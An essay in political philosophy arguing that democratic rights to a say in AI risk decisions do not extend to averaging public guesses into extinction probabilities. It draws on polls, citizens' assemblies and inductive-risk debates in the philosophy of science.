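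1. People exposed to a grave risk have a right to a say in whether anybody imposes it on them.
2. Whether to impose the risk depends on how probable the harm is.
3. So the people exposed have a right to a say in what the probability is.

The democratic argument for counting public opinion in estimates of extinction risk has mostly correct premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. If the argument worked, the public's forecasting record would be irrelevant, since nobody throws away a ballot because the voter is bad at predicting.

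### Who has a right to a say

The first premise applies the *all-affected principle*, which the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed in *After the Revolution?* (1970). The principle holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government.

Being affected by a decision doesn't always give someone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but they have no right to vote on it, because her life is hers. This example gives little support to an AI company that wants to decide alone, since nobody has a comparable right to risk other people's lives.

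The principle also makes it hard to determine who belongs in the electorate. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't know whom a decision affects until we know what the decision is, and that depends on who takes part in making it. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. On most subjects that would give votes to an absurd number of people, but it isn't absurd for human extinction, which affects everyone alive, including children, who can't vote, and citizens of countries with no AI industry.

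The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has explained why we can't require a person's consent for every risk of death imposed on them, as some people think we should. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so giving each person a veto would end driving and most of modern life. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes instead that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from other people's cars and get ambulances and deliveries in return.

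AI might meet Hansson's condition if its benefits were large and widely shared, but people would want to argue about whether they are. Because billions of people are affected, neither going ahead nor stopping could get unanimous consent. The right to a say therefore has to be a share in a collective decision, and some people will bear a risk they voted against.

### When the decision depends on the probability

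Suppose a government will allow a kind of AI only if the chance of extinction is below some limit. It doesn't need to know the exact chance, only whether it is below the limit. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and specialists put it at 3%. If the limit is 0.1%, AI fails on both estimates, and if it is 5%, AI passes on both. The disagreement between the two groups affects the decision only if the limit lies between their estimates.

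Many decisions depend less on the size of the risk than on how much a policy would change it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% but thinks a pause would make no difference has less reason to support a pause than someone who puts it at 2% and thinks a pause would halve it. Pollsters have asked about the total risk far more often than about how much a policy would change it.

So the decision does depend on probabilities, though sometimes only loosely, and not always on the one in the headlines.

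### From the decision to the number

A patient has the right to refuse an operation, and that decision depends on the chance of dying in surgery. The right to refuse doesn't give the patient a say in what that chance is. If it is 3% according to the hospital's records and the patient guesses 0.1%, a surgeon who respects the patient will explain the 3% figure. Averaging the two and writing 1.55% on the consent form would mislead the patient.

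The averaging could even lead to an operation at a risk the patient would not accept. Suppose this patient would accept a risk of up to 2%. The hospital's figure is above that limit, so the operation should not go ahead. But the patient's own low guess brings the average below 2%, which would allow it. The same could happen to a public that underestimates the danger from AI but is willing to accept very little of it.

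In general form, the inference is that a right to a say in a decision brings a right to a say in everything the decision depends on. By that reasoning, a town that votes on whether to build a bridge could also vote on how much weight steel can hold. As a defender could point out, the strength of steel is known and the chance of extinction is someone's judgement, but an uncertain estimate is still an attempt to fit the evidence. If people adjust it out of respect for those who disagree, it becomes a compromise, and a government that relies on it will be wrong about the danger more often.

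A better reply is that whoever controls the number can control the decision. Officials who want a project to go ahead can commission a low estimate, and the public's vote will then have little effect. The patient in the example has some protection against this, including the right to see how the hospital arrived at 3% and to ask another surgeon. Citizens have a similar claim to know who made an estimate of AI risk, who paid for it and which experts disagree. They may also have a claim to settle any value judgements in it. None of these rights requires including citizens' own guesses in the average.

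### Aims, means and authority

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a division of labour of this kind in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and later work. In his view, citizens should choose their society's aims, including how to trade one against another, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens would therefore decide how much risk of extinction to accept for faster medical research, but not how likely a particular system is to escape human control, which is a question about means and facts.

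This only works if the experts serve the aims citizens have chosen, but citizens can't check the experts' work themselves. Christiano relies partly on people whose knowledge overlaps. A legislator's adviser may understand enough economics to notice when an economist is bluffing, and a journalist may understand enough to question the adviser. Christiano also sees expert opinion as a filter that removes proposals no credible theory supports and leaves citizens and politicians to choose among the rest.

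Both parts of this picture hold less well for AI. Few people outside the companies have seen the most advanced systems before release, so few outsiders could notice a bluff. The filter is also coarse, because it would let through both the specialists' and the superforecasters' estimates from the XPT, which differ by a factor of eight. But the remedy for poor oversight is more people who can check the experts, and an opinion poll doesn't provide them.

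David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a person may know better than everyone else what should be done and still have no right to make them do it. He calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". Any group put forward to rule because of its wisdom may have biases that others can reasonably object to, even if nobody can prove them. AI researchers are an example, since many own shares in the companies whose products they would be judging.

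Estlund's point counts against letting forecasters decide how much risk everyone else should bear, however accurate they are. It doesn't support lay estimates of that risk, because having a right to decide doesn't make citizens experts.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, challenges this separation. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that including more people tends to produce better decisions because a larger group contains more ways of thinking. If she is right, democratic and epistemic reasons both favour inclusion.

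Part of her case comes from a mathematical result that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, each person searches for a better solution to a problem until they get stuck. Someone who thinks differently may be able to continue from there, so a varied group stops only where all its members are stuck. Under certain conditions, the varied group does better than a group of the best individuals, who tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places.

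The model assumes that everyone can recognise a better solution once somebody has found it, which is realistic for some political problems. If a nurse points out that a proposed ban would also remove a diagnostic tool, everyone in the room can see that the ban needs an exception. But when one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 20%, the group can't recognise the better estimate in the same way. Landemore's argument is also about groups that talk and then vote, while poll respondents never meet. So where the two grounds overlap, they support giving the public a larger part in decisions about AI, which her own recent work has turned to.

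### Who chooses what to estimate

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a different complaint, about the people who study existential risk and how they define it. They argue that the field has not properly addressed the variety of human values or the dangers of exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the field's dominant outlook the "Techno-Utopian Approach". It defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value and takes its view of value from utilitarianism, transhumanism and longtermism. They say most people don't share those values, although the field claims to be concerned with humanity as a whole.

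The definition changes what counts as a disaster. If humanity survived for a million years in modest comfort but never spread beyond Earth, some in the field would call that an existential catastrophe, because so much potential value would be lost. Many other people would call it a great success. So the probability of "existential catastrophe" might not be the probability that most of the public wants to know.

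The best case for public involvement in an estimate concerns the choice of which outcomes to estimate. Citizens could reasonably ask for separate estimates of extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of political control, so that they can decide how much each matters to them. Once they have defined an outcome, their preferences don't affect how probable it is.

Democratic control over which dangers researchers study could lead to neglect of those the public overlooks. In December 2022, only 7% of Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's sample listed AI among the most likely causes of extinction. A research budget that followed public attention would have given AI risk very little money when early work was most useful. It seems wiser to let the public influence which outcomes governments act on while leaving scholars free to study dangers that few people worry about.

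### Two separate conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, separates the scientific question from the democratic one. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be done safely and under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories.

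Each condition works as a veto, so the ban would stay if either scientists or the public weren't satisfied, even if the other group was. An average doesn't work this way, because a high enough figure from one group can offset a low one from the other.

The institute published an American poll with the statement. In it, 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). These respondents seem to accept something like Christiano's division of labour, since they would leave the judgement of safety to scientists. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated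 development, including anyone who was unsure.

The statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, how much support is "strong" or which country's public has to give it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, collected the main objections in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (written as thezvi). Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that enforcing such a ban would take global coordination, which might be worse than the race. He also didn't see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. Mowshowitz answered that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the aim should be to lower the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. One of his readers doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions.

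The reader is probably right about the past, but few of those inventions could have killed everyone. Ball's objection is harder to answer, because a requirement for public approval would not stop a government that ignores its public. Campaigners have still kept the two conditions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, repeats them with one small change. In the text on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, scientists have to agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, where the 2025 statement said "will". This is a weaker demand, because a company could still develop superintelligence carelessly even if a safe way existed.

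### How much risk people would accept

Mowshowitz's "acceptable level" is something the public could help to set. *Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a harm that a person or a public would accept in return for stated benefits, which makes it a natural source for the limit *t*. Few surveys have asked about it. In one from 2025, which Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes, 933 Australians considered several trade-offs:

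| Trade-off or standard | Result |
|---|---|
| A 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would not accept it |
| A 10-year delay to advanced AI that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A delay of 50 years | A majority would support it |
| AI at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expect it |

The "4,000 times" in Noetel's title compares AI with aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, almost the same number as the XPT superforecasters' estimates imply. They gave a 0.38% chance of losing all eight billion people and a further chance, roughly 1.75%, of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of them. That comes to about 44 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 590,000 a year.

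The comparison takes the standard from the public and the probability from forecasters. It would be useless if the probability also came from the public, because the result would depend on how the question was asked. When asked for odds, the XPT graduates answered 1 in 30 million, which implies about four expected deaths a year, so AI would easily pass the aviation test. It would fail by a factor of about 14,000 on the 2% they gave when asked for a percentage.

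Respondents' risk tolerance suits the democratic role better than their estimates of the probability of extinction because it concerns what they want. A forecaster can correct their estimates but doesn't know better than they do how much danger they are willing to accept. Their risk tolerance also stays useful when the evidence changes. If new research halves the estimated risk, a government can compare the new figure with the same limit on acceptable risk, whereas an earlier poll of how likely people thought extinction was would be out of date.

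Answers about how much risk people would tolerate also have framing problems. At least 44% of the Australians (94 + 50 − 100) expected AI to be as safe as flying but didn't reject a 1% risk of catastrophe. They may have thought that curing climate change justified a risk that a flight doesn't. Or they may have agreed with "as safe as aviation" because it sounds sensible, without having a number in mind. Similarly, people who supported a 50-year delay could have meant only that safety matters, without considering that most of them would die before the benefits arrived. A careful survey would randomly vary the benefits and the odds and check whether the answers changed in a sensible direction.

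Experts and the public seem to want different things from AI, which is a reason not to let experts alone decide what risk is acceptable. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how academic AI experts and the general public value possible developments in AI. Perceived risk lowered both groups' valuations by about the same amount (coefficients of −0.48 and −0.50), but perceived benefits raised the experts' valuations more. Experts would therefore probably set a looser limit on risk than the public would, even if both groups agreed on every probability.

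AI companies now write most of the limits themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for how it defines its risk tolerance. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public what level of risk is acceptable, sought a regulator's guidance on it or compared its approach with norms in other industries.

### Whether polls express the public's will

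A poll about decisions avoids the mistake of asking the public for a probability. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked about the two separately. Respondents moved a slider to show how likely they thought extinction from AI was in the next decade or two. They also said whether society should speed up, maintain, slow down or indefinitely pause AI progress, and who should manage the risks. The slider started at zero, which may have lowered the estimates, but policymakers can use the policy answers without the estimates.

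Recent American polls on AI policy are fairly consistent. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 47% of respondents wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News reported the same month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

It is still doubtful whether such answers amount to the public's will. In his early-1970s lecture *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that polls wrongly assume that everyone has an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. Respondents also don't decide anything. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI companies should stop doesn't have to consider the effect on a relative's job or a rival country's programme, and nobody will hold them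 responsible for the result.

Individual voters, like poll respondents, have very little influence, and many know little about the issues. But an election follows a campaign in which each side has had a reason to attack the other's proposals, and people know in advance that the result will bind them. Poll respondents get no warning, and the results of a poll aren't binding on anyone.

The political scientist Sidney Verba made the opposite case in 1995. People who write to legislators, donate money or attend meetings are richer and better educated than average, whereas a good random sample gives everyone the same chance of being heard. This is a serious point in favour of polls on AI, because companies can afford lobbyists and most citizens can't. Polls are a useful check on what organised groups say the public wants, but they aren't a form of consent.

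National polls also leave out nearly everyone the all-affected principle would include. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and Australians about 0.3%. If every American accepted a 1% risk of extinction in return for cheaper medicine, about 96% of the people exposed to it would not have been asked.

### Deliberation

Some political scientists have tried to find out what people would want if they had time to think. In a *deliberative poll*, a method James Fishkin developed, organisers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question competing experts, and then take the same survey again. A *citizens' assembly* also uses people chosen by lot, but it usually meets for longer and writes recommendations.

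Both methods have been tried on AI, though not on whether to accept a risk of extinction. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about AI chatbots. By the end, majorities in all four countries would accept chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to an AI. In early 2024, the Belgian government invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing the future of AI in Europe. They wrote messages for politicians, so there are no before-and-after percentages.

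A South Korean case shows more clearly how opinion on a dangerous technology can change. In 2017 the government stopped work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish them. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 to reflect the population. The 471 who completed the process studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days.

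| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 59.5% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | (not offered) |

Both sides gained from the undecided, but those who wanted to finish the reactors gained nearly twice as much. A majority of the same panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The government followed the result. The panel heard the engineers and their critics and then decided whether to finish the reactors, but nobody averaged its guesses about the chance of a meltdown with the engineers' estimates.

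The organisers of the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 also surveyed people before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

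The audience had also chosen to attend. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey with the same wording. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. No second speaker argued that the danger is small. Soares and Kestin then wrote the paper together. They acknowledge most of these limits, including the possibility that people felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. The event shows that one persuasive evening can change some interested people's views, but it can't show what the public would think because it had no random sample or opposing experts.

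Critics of deliberation say that better-designed events have a milder form of the same problem, because the organisers choose the question, the briefing papers and the experts. Meta sponsored a discussion of how chatbots should behave, which takes for granted that companies should build them. An assembly on AI risk could reach quite different conclusions depending on whether it first heard from a safety researcher or from a cancer patient hoping for a cure. Organisers can reduce their influence by letting each side write its own material, as in South Korea, and by questioning a control group that takes no part. The most convincing check, which nobody appears to have done for AI, would be for two organisers with opposite views to run the same process separately and get similar results.

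The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that when an assembly changes its mind, the rest of the public has not changed its mind with it. If 500 people come to accept a 1% risk after a month of study while most citizens still reject it, following even a well-designed assembly means asking everyone else to defer to people they didn't choose. Ireland avoided this by holding a referendum after its citizens' assembly on abortion. In the assembly, 64% voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. In the 2018 referendum, which asked a different question, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

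No referendum could cover everyone exposed to AI risk. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare if they doubt the others. On this account, companies and governments would all prefer to slow down together, but each races ahead because it can't be sure its rivals will slow down too. Outside evaluators could report whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But they argue that rivals will have little reason to trust the reports if the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk thresholds.

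A global assembly would at least correct the bias of national samples. If its members reflected the world's population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 40 Americans and 170 Chinese. The Chinese members might not be able to speak freely, though, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would have to follow the result. Groups such as Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, will have to persuade governments to listen before an assembly can have much effect on the pace of AI development. Until then, an assembly could still present the competing estimates to a cross-section of humanity and then ask them how much risk they would accept and for what, which no poll has done.

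## Whether the probability can be kept free of values

If citizens are to choose society's aims while experts estimate the facts, experts must be able to estimate a risk without taking sides on those aims. Many philosophers of science doubt that they can. If these philosophers are right, an expert's estimate of a 3% chance of extinction depends partly on a judgment about what matters, and the public could fairly ask why the expert should be the one to make that judgment.

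### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term from Carl Hempel.

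Let *p* be the probability that a hypothesis is true, *a* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × *r*. Accepting is therefore better when:

p > a / (a + r)

If passing a poisonous medicine is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, *p* has to be above 99.9%. If passing faulty buckles is only four times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough. No laboratory can measure *a* and *r*, because they express how much people care about each outcome.

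Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they hadn't wanted to be surer. The same questions apply to anyone who announces that an AI system is safe. They have decided what chance of catastrophe is small enough to ignore, and the people exposed to that risk have a claim to take part in the decision.

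### Jeffrey's reply

A forecaster can put the chance of AI extinction at 3% without judging whether AI is safe. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should always report probabilities in this way and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. Suppose tests give a 99% probability that the batch is clean. A doctor might want 99.9% before injecting children, while a vet might settle for 95% for pet monkeys. Accepting the batch would give the doctor bad advice and rejecting it would give the vet bad advice, but reporting the 99% lets each apply their own threshold.

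Another good reason to keep the harm of errors out of a reported probability is that the harm can be counted twice. Suppose a government thinks that wrongly allowing an AI system would be 99 times as bad as wrongly stopping it. It should then stop the system if the chance of disaster is above 1%. If a forecaster believes the chance is 0.5% but reports 1.5% to be on the safe side, the government will stop a system that it should allow by its own standards. The government's 1% threshold already reflects how bad the disaster would be, and the forecaster has adjusted for it again.

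Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* is accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he conceded that his view required a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability. He considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest difficulties in finding such a theory, and acknowledged that such difficulties might be fatal.

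Rudner's objection is weaker against a credence, which is a report of what someone believes. If a forecaster thinks 1% and 5% are equally plausible figures for the risk, her credence is 3%, and she can say so without accepting either figure or asking which mistake would be worse. She can also say how much she trusts that 3%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it expresses high confidence that a quantity is "likely" to lie in some range (Dethier 2023).

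In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the format in which they must report their views. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability is between 0.1% and 10%, but the official form has room for only one number. Her evidence doesn't determine which number to give, so she may reasonably consider whether overstating or understating the risk would do more harm. A form that allowed ranges would help, though she would still have to choose the endpoints.

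### Choices made before the number

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) moved the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main example is an influential 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the female rats' livers for tumours. Others examined the same slides in 1980 and 1990, and the counts differed each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review, at the paper industry's request, settled their disagreements by majority vote.

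Calling every doubtful growth harmless would make dioxin look safer than it may be and could lead to weak regulation, while calling every one malignant could impose needless costs on industry. An official who sees only the final count can't correct for this, because they can't tell how the pathologists classified the doubtful cases.

Toxicologists also had to choose a model for doses lower than those they had tested. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain threshold, while others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The rat study couldn't show which assumption was right, because with only 50 animals at each dose, it could not have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

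Douglas gives values only an *indirect* role in such choices. Values can help a scientist decide which errors to guard against, but wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

An ideal forecaster could avoid even this indirect role for values. She would give every doubtful slide a probability of being malignant and every model a weight. If she gave equal weight to a model of AI that implied a 10% chance of extinction and one that implied 0.1%, she would report 5.05% without accepting either. Real forecasters can't do this for everything. They consider a few models, ignore the rest and stop looking for evidence when they run out of time or patience. Stopping is an action with consequences, so Rudner's argument applies to it. Jeffrey is right about the number a forecaster should report given everything she has considered, but he has no answer to Douglas about how the forecaster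 decides what to consider.

### What goes into an extinction figure

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of human extinction from AI. Forecasters therefore have unusually wide discretion.

The probability of a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes a definition that covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". This definition might not count it as a catastrophe if machines replaced humanity and flourished, though most people surely would. Choosing a definition here is a value judgement, as it is with the definition that Cremer and Kemp criticise. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly uses inductive risk to argue that social and political values should influence how people define artificial general intelligence, because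 the definition can have large social effects. Other disputes over definition need only a clear rule. If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war that killed everyone, forecasters could count this as extinction from AI or from nuclear weapons, as long as they all did the same.

The time horizon also just needs to be stated clearly. If the danger were 0.1% every year, the probability of extinction would be 1% over 10 years, about 7% by 2100 and 39% over 500 years, and all three figures would follow from the same belief. Values matter when someone decides which horizon to act on. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records two speakers who thought the danger less urgent because it is distant, and another who said people have evolved to discount future generations. How much we owe to people in 2400 is a moral question, but the answer doesn't change the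 probability that humanity will survive until then.

Forecasters must also decide whether to assume that people will try to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% without strong safety measures and 1% with them, and that governments have an 80% chance of adopting them. The overall probability is then 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). A government deciding whether to adopt the measures should compare the 10% with the 1% and ignore the 2.8%, which already includes a guess about what it will decide. The public can help decide which measures are worth comparing, but not how well each would work.

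Disputes over which model or *reference class* to use are mostly about evidence. A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst estimates a probability, such as the accident records of similar drivers that a car insurer uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that AI extinction has no reference class. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* went further and said that nobody can validly give a probability to something without precedents and known mechanisms. That rule is too strict, because governments would still have to act on some view of the danger, but these gaps are a good reason to distrust precise figures.

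Some analysts list the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and treat any future in which they all fail as doom. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that the list may be incomplete, which would make the estimate too high. If each of four ways of surviving has a 50% chance of failing, given that those listed before it have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If the analyst has overlooked a fifth like them, the probability is about 3.1%, and a public vote can't reveal whether a fifth exists.

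*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that analysts can separate the question of how likely doom is from the question of how much risk to accept. It divides the probability of doom into four components, reports finding no expert estimates of them, and makes no prediction. Instead, it examines how high a probability society should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Forecasters who do give a figure can at least publish their assumptions, as Robins (2025) set out to do in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, so that readers who reject an assumption can work out their own figure.

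### Dread

Lay people's figures may contain values more directly. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of dozens of technologies and activities. The ratings depended partly on expected deaths, but also on how much people dreaded a hazard, whether they could control it and how unfamiliar it was. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an average year. They expected far more deaths in a disastrous year, and they particularly dreaded such a disaster.

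People may reasonably treat two hazards that each kill 100 people a year differently if one kills mountaineers who chose the danger and the other kills children who didn't. But because people weigh such differences, "risk" is a poor word to use when asking for a probability. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* notes that it can mean an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. In the last sense, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could correctly call the risk enormous.

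Slovic's findings suggest that people will rate the "risk" of AI extinction highly even if they think it improbable, because it is new, would kill everyone and would be almost impossible for an individual to prevent. People might also give a high number when a pollster asks how likely it is. Someone with no probability in mind may answer an easier question, such as how frightening the idea is, and the "probability" they give will then partly reflect how bad they think extinction would be.

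### Testing this on AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* allows a partial test, because Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked separately about likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value. They surveyed 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on six-point scales that the researchers converted to a range of −100 to +100. These results are from the August 2025 version.

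| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity within ten years: likelihood | −76.0 | −19.8 |
| The same scenario: personal risk | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| The same scenario: overall value | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| All scenarios: weight of risk in overall value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| All scenarios: weight of benefit in overall value | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| All scenarios: correlation between risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
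| All scenarios: correlation between likelihood and value | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Both groups gave benefits more weight than risks, by a factor of about 3.2 for experts and about 1.9 for the public. In the study's 2024 version, the groups differed mainly over benefits, but there too the experts gave benefits more weight relative to risks than the public did.

The public's ratings of risk and benefit were also closely linked, and people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. A technology can be both dangerous and useful, so many respondents may have been expressing a general like or dislike of AI in both answers. This fits Slovic's account of what people mean by "risk".

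There is much less evidence that dislike affected the public's ratings of likelihood. If people thought AI developments more likely because they seemed bad, likelihood should have risen as value fell, but the two were almost unrelated. Likelihood did rise slightly with perceived risk, but the correlation of 0.21 accounts for under 5% of the variation. Experts who valued the developments more also thought them more likely. That could be wishful thinking, or some experts may by chance have been given scenarios that were both likelier and better. These correlations cover all the scenarios, so they can't rule out an effect of dread on answers about extinction. The data are public, so someone could check the extinction scenario separately.

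The ratings of extinction are crude in any case. The public's likelihood rating of −19.8 converts to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, but not to a probability of 40%, because the steps on the scale had no stated probabilities. The public also rated the destruction of humanity almost exactly as bad as AI causing personal loneliness (−43.4 against −43.5), and few people can really think these equally bad. The typical respondent finished the whole survey in about ten minutes, and Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that it captured emotional reactions more than careful judgements. Each expert rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about 25 experts would have rated the extinction scenario.

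### Errors or expressions of value

Legal scholars have argued over how governments should respond to such fears. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein blamed many public fears on mental shortcuts that exaggerate danger. He proposed giving more power to experts who are insulated from politics and weigh costs against benefits.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society should be organised, a tendency they call *cultural cognition*. People who distrust big business may find it easier than its admirers do to believe that its products are dangerous. Unlike Sunstein's theory, this explains why members of the public disagree so sharply about guns, climate change and nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues concluded that handing decisions to experts removes errors but also cuts the law off from ordinary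 people's ideas of a good society. They saw a possible defence of Sunstein's proposal, which is that technical analysis might keep the law out of a bitter contest between ways of life.

Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a cause of error. Officials shouldn't neglect people's values, he wrote, but it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) that anyone committed to democracy can't simply dismiss popular views of risk as failures of reasoning.

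Kahan returned to the dispute in *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?* about ten years later. He and his colleagues found that the people most inclined to careful reasoning were the most polarised on climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. If mental shortcuts caused these disagreements, such people should disagree less. In experiments, they used their skill to find support for their own side and explain away evidence against it.

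These findings count against Sunstein's explanation of the fears, but they support his view that officials needn't treat them as facts. As Kahan explains, one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can harm their relationships with friends and neighbours if it offends them, so it makes sense for each person to side with their group. When everyone does this, society is slow to recognise real dangers. A belief can therefore express a sincere value and still be wrong. Someone's resentment of technology companies' power might lead them to say that AI will probably destroy humanity. That resentment may deserve a political response, such as stricter competition law, but it is irrelevant to the probability of extinction.

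### Where the public's values could enter

Values enter extinction estimates mostly when forecasters choose what to estimate and how to handle doubt that the evidence can't remove. A public body could choose which outcomes official estimates must cover, and whether regulators should use the more cautious of two models when the evidence doesn't favour either.

American regulation of cancer-causing chemicals shows how this can work. For chemicals that damage DNA, regulators assume that no dose is perfectly safe. They then set an acceptable lifetime cancer risk, which Douglas gives as one in a million, and toxicologists estimate the corresponding dose. Citizens can campaign for a stricter limit or a different assumption about low doses.

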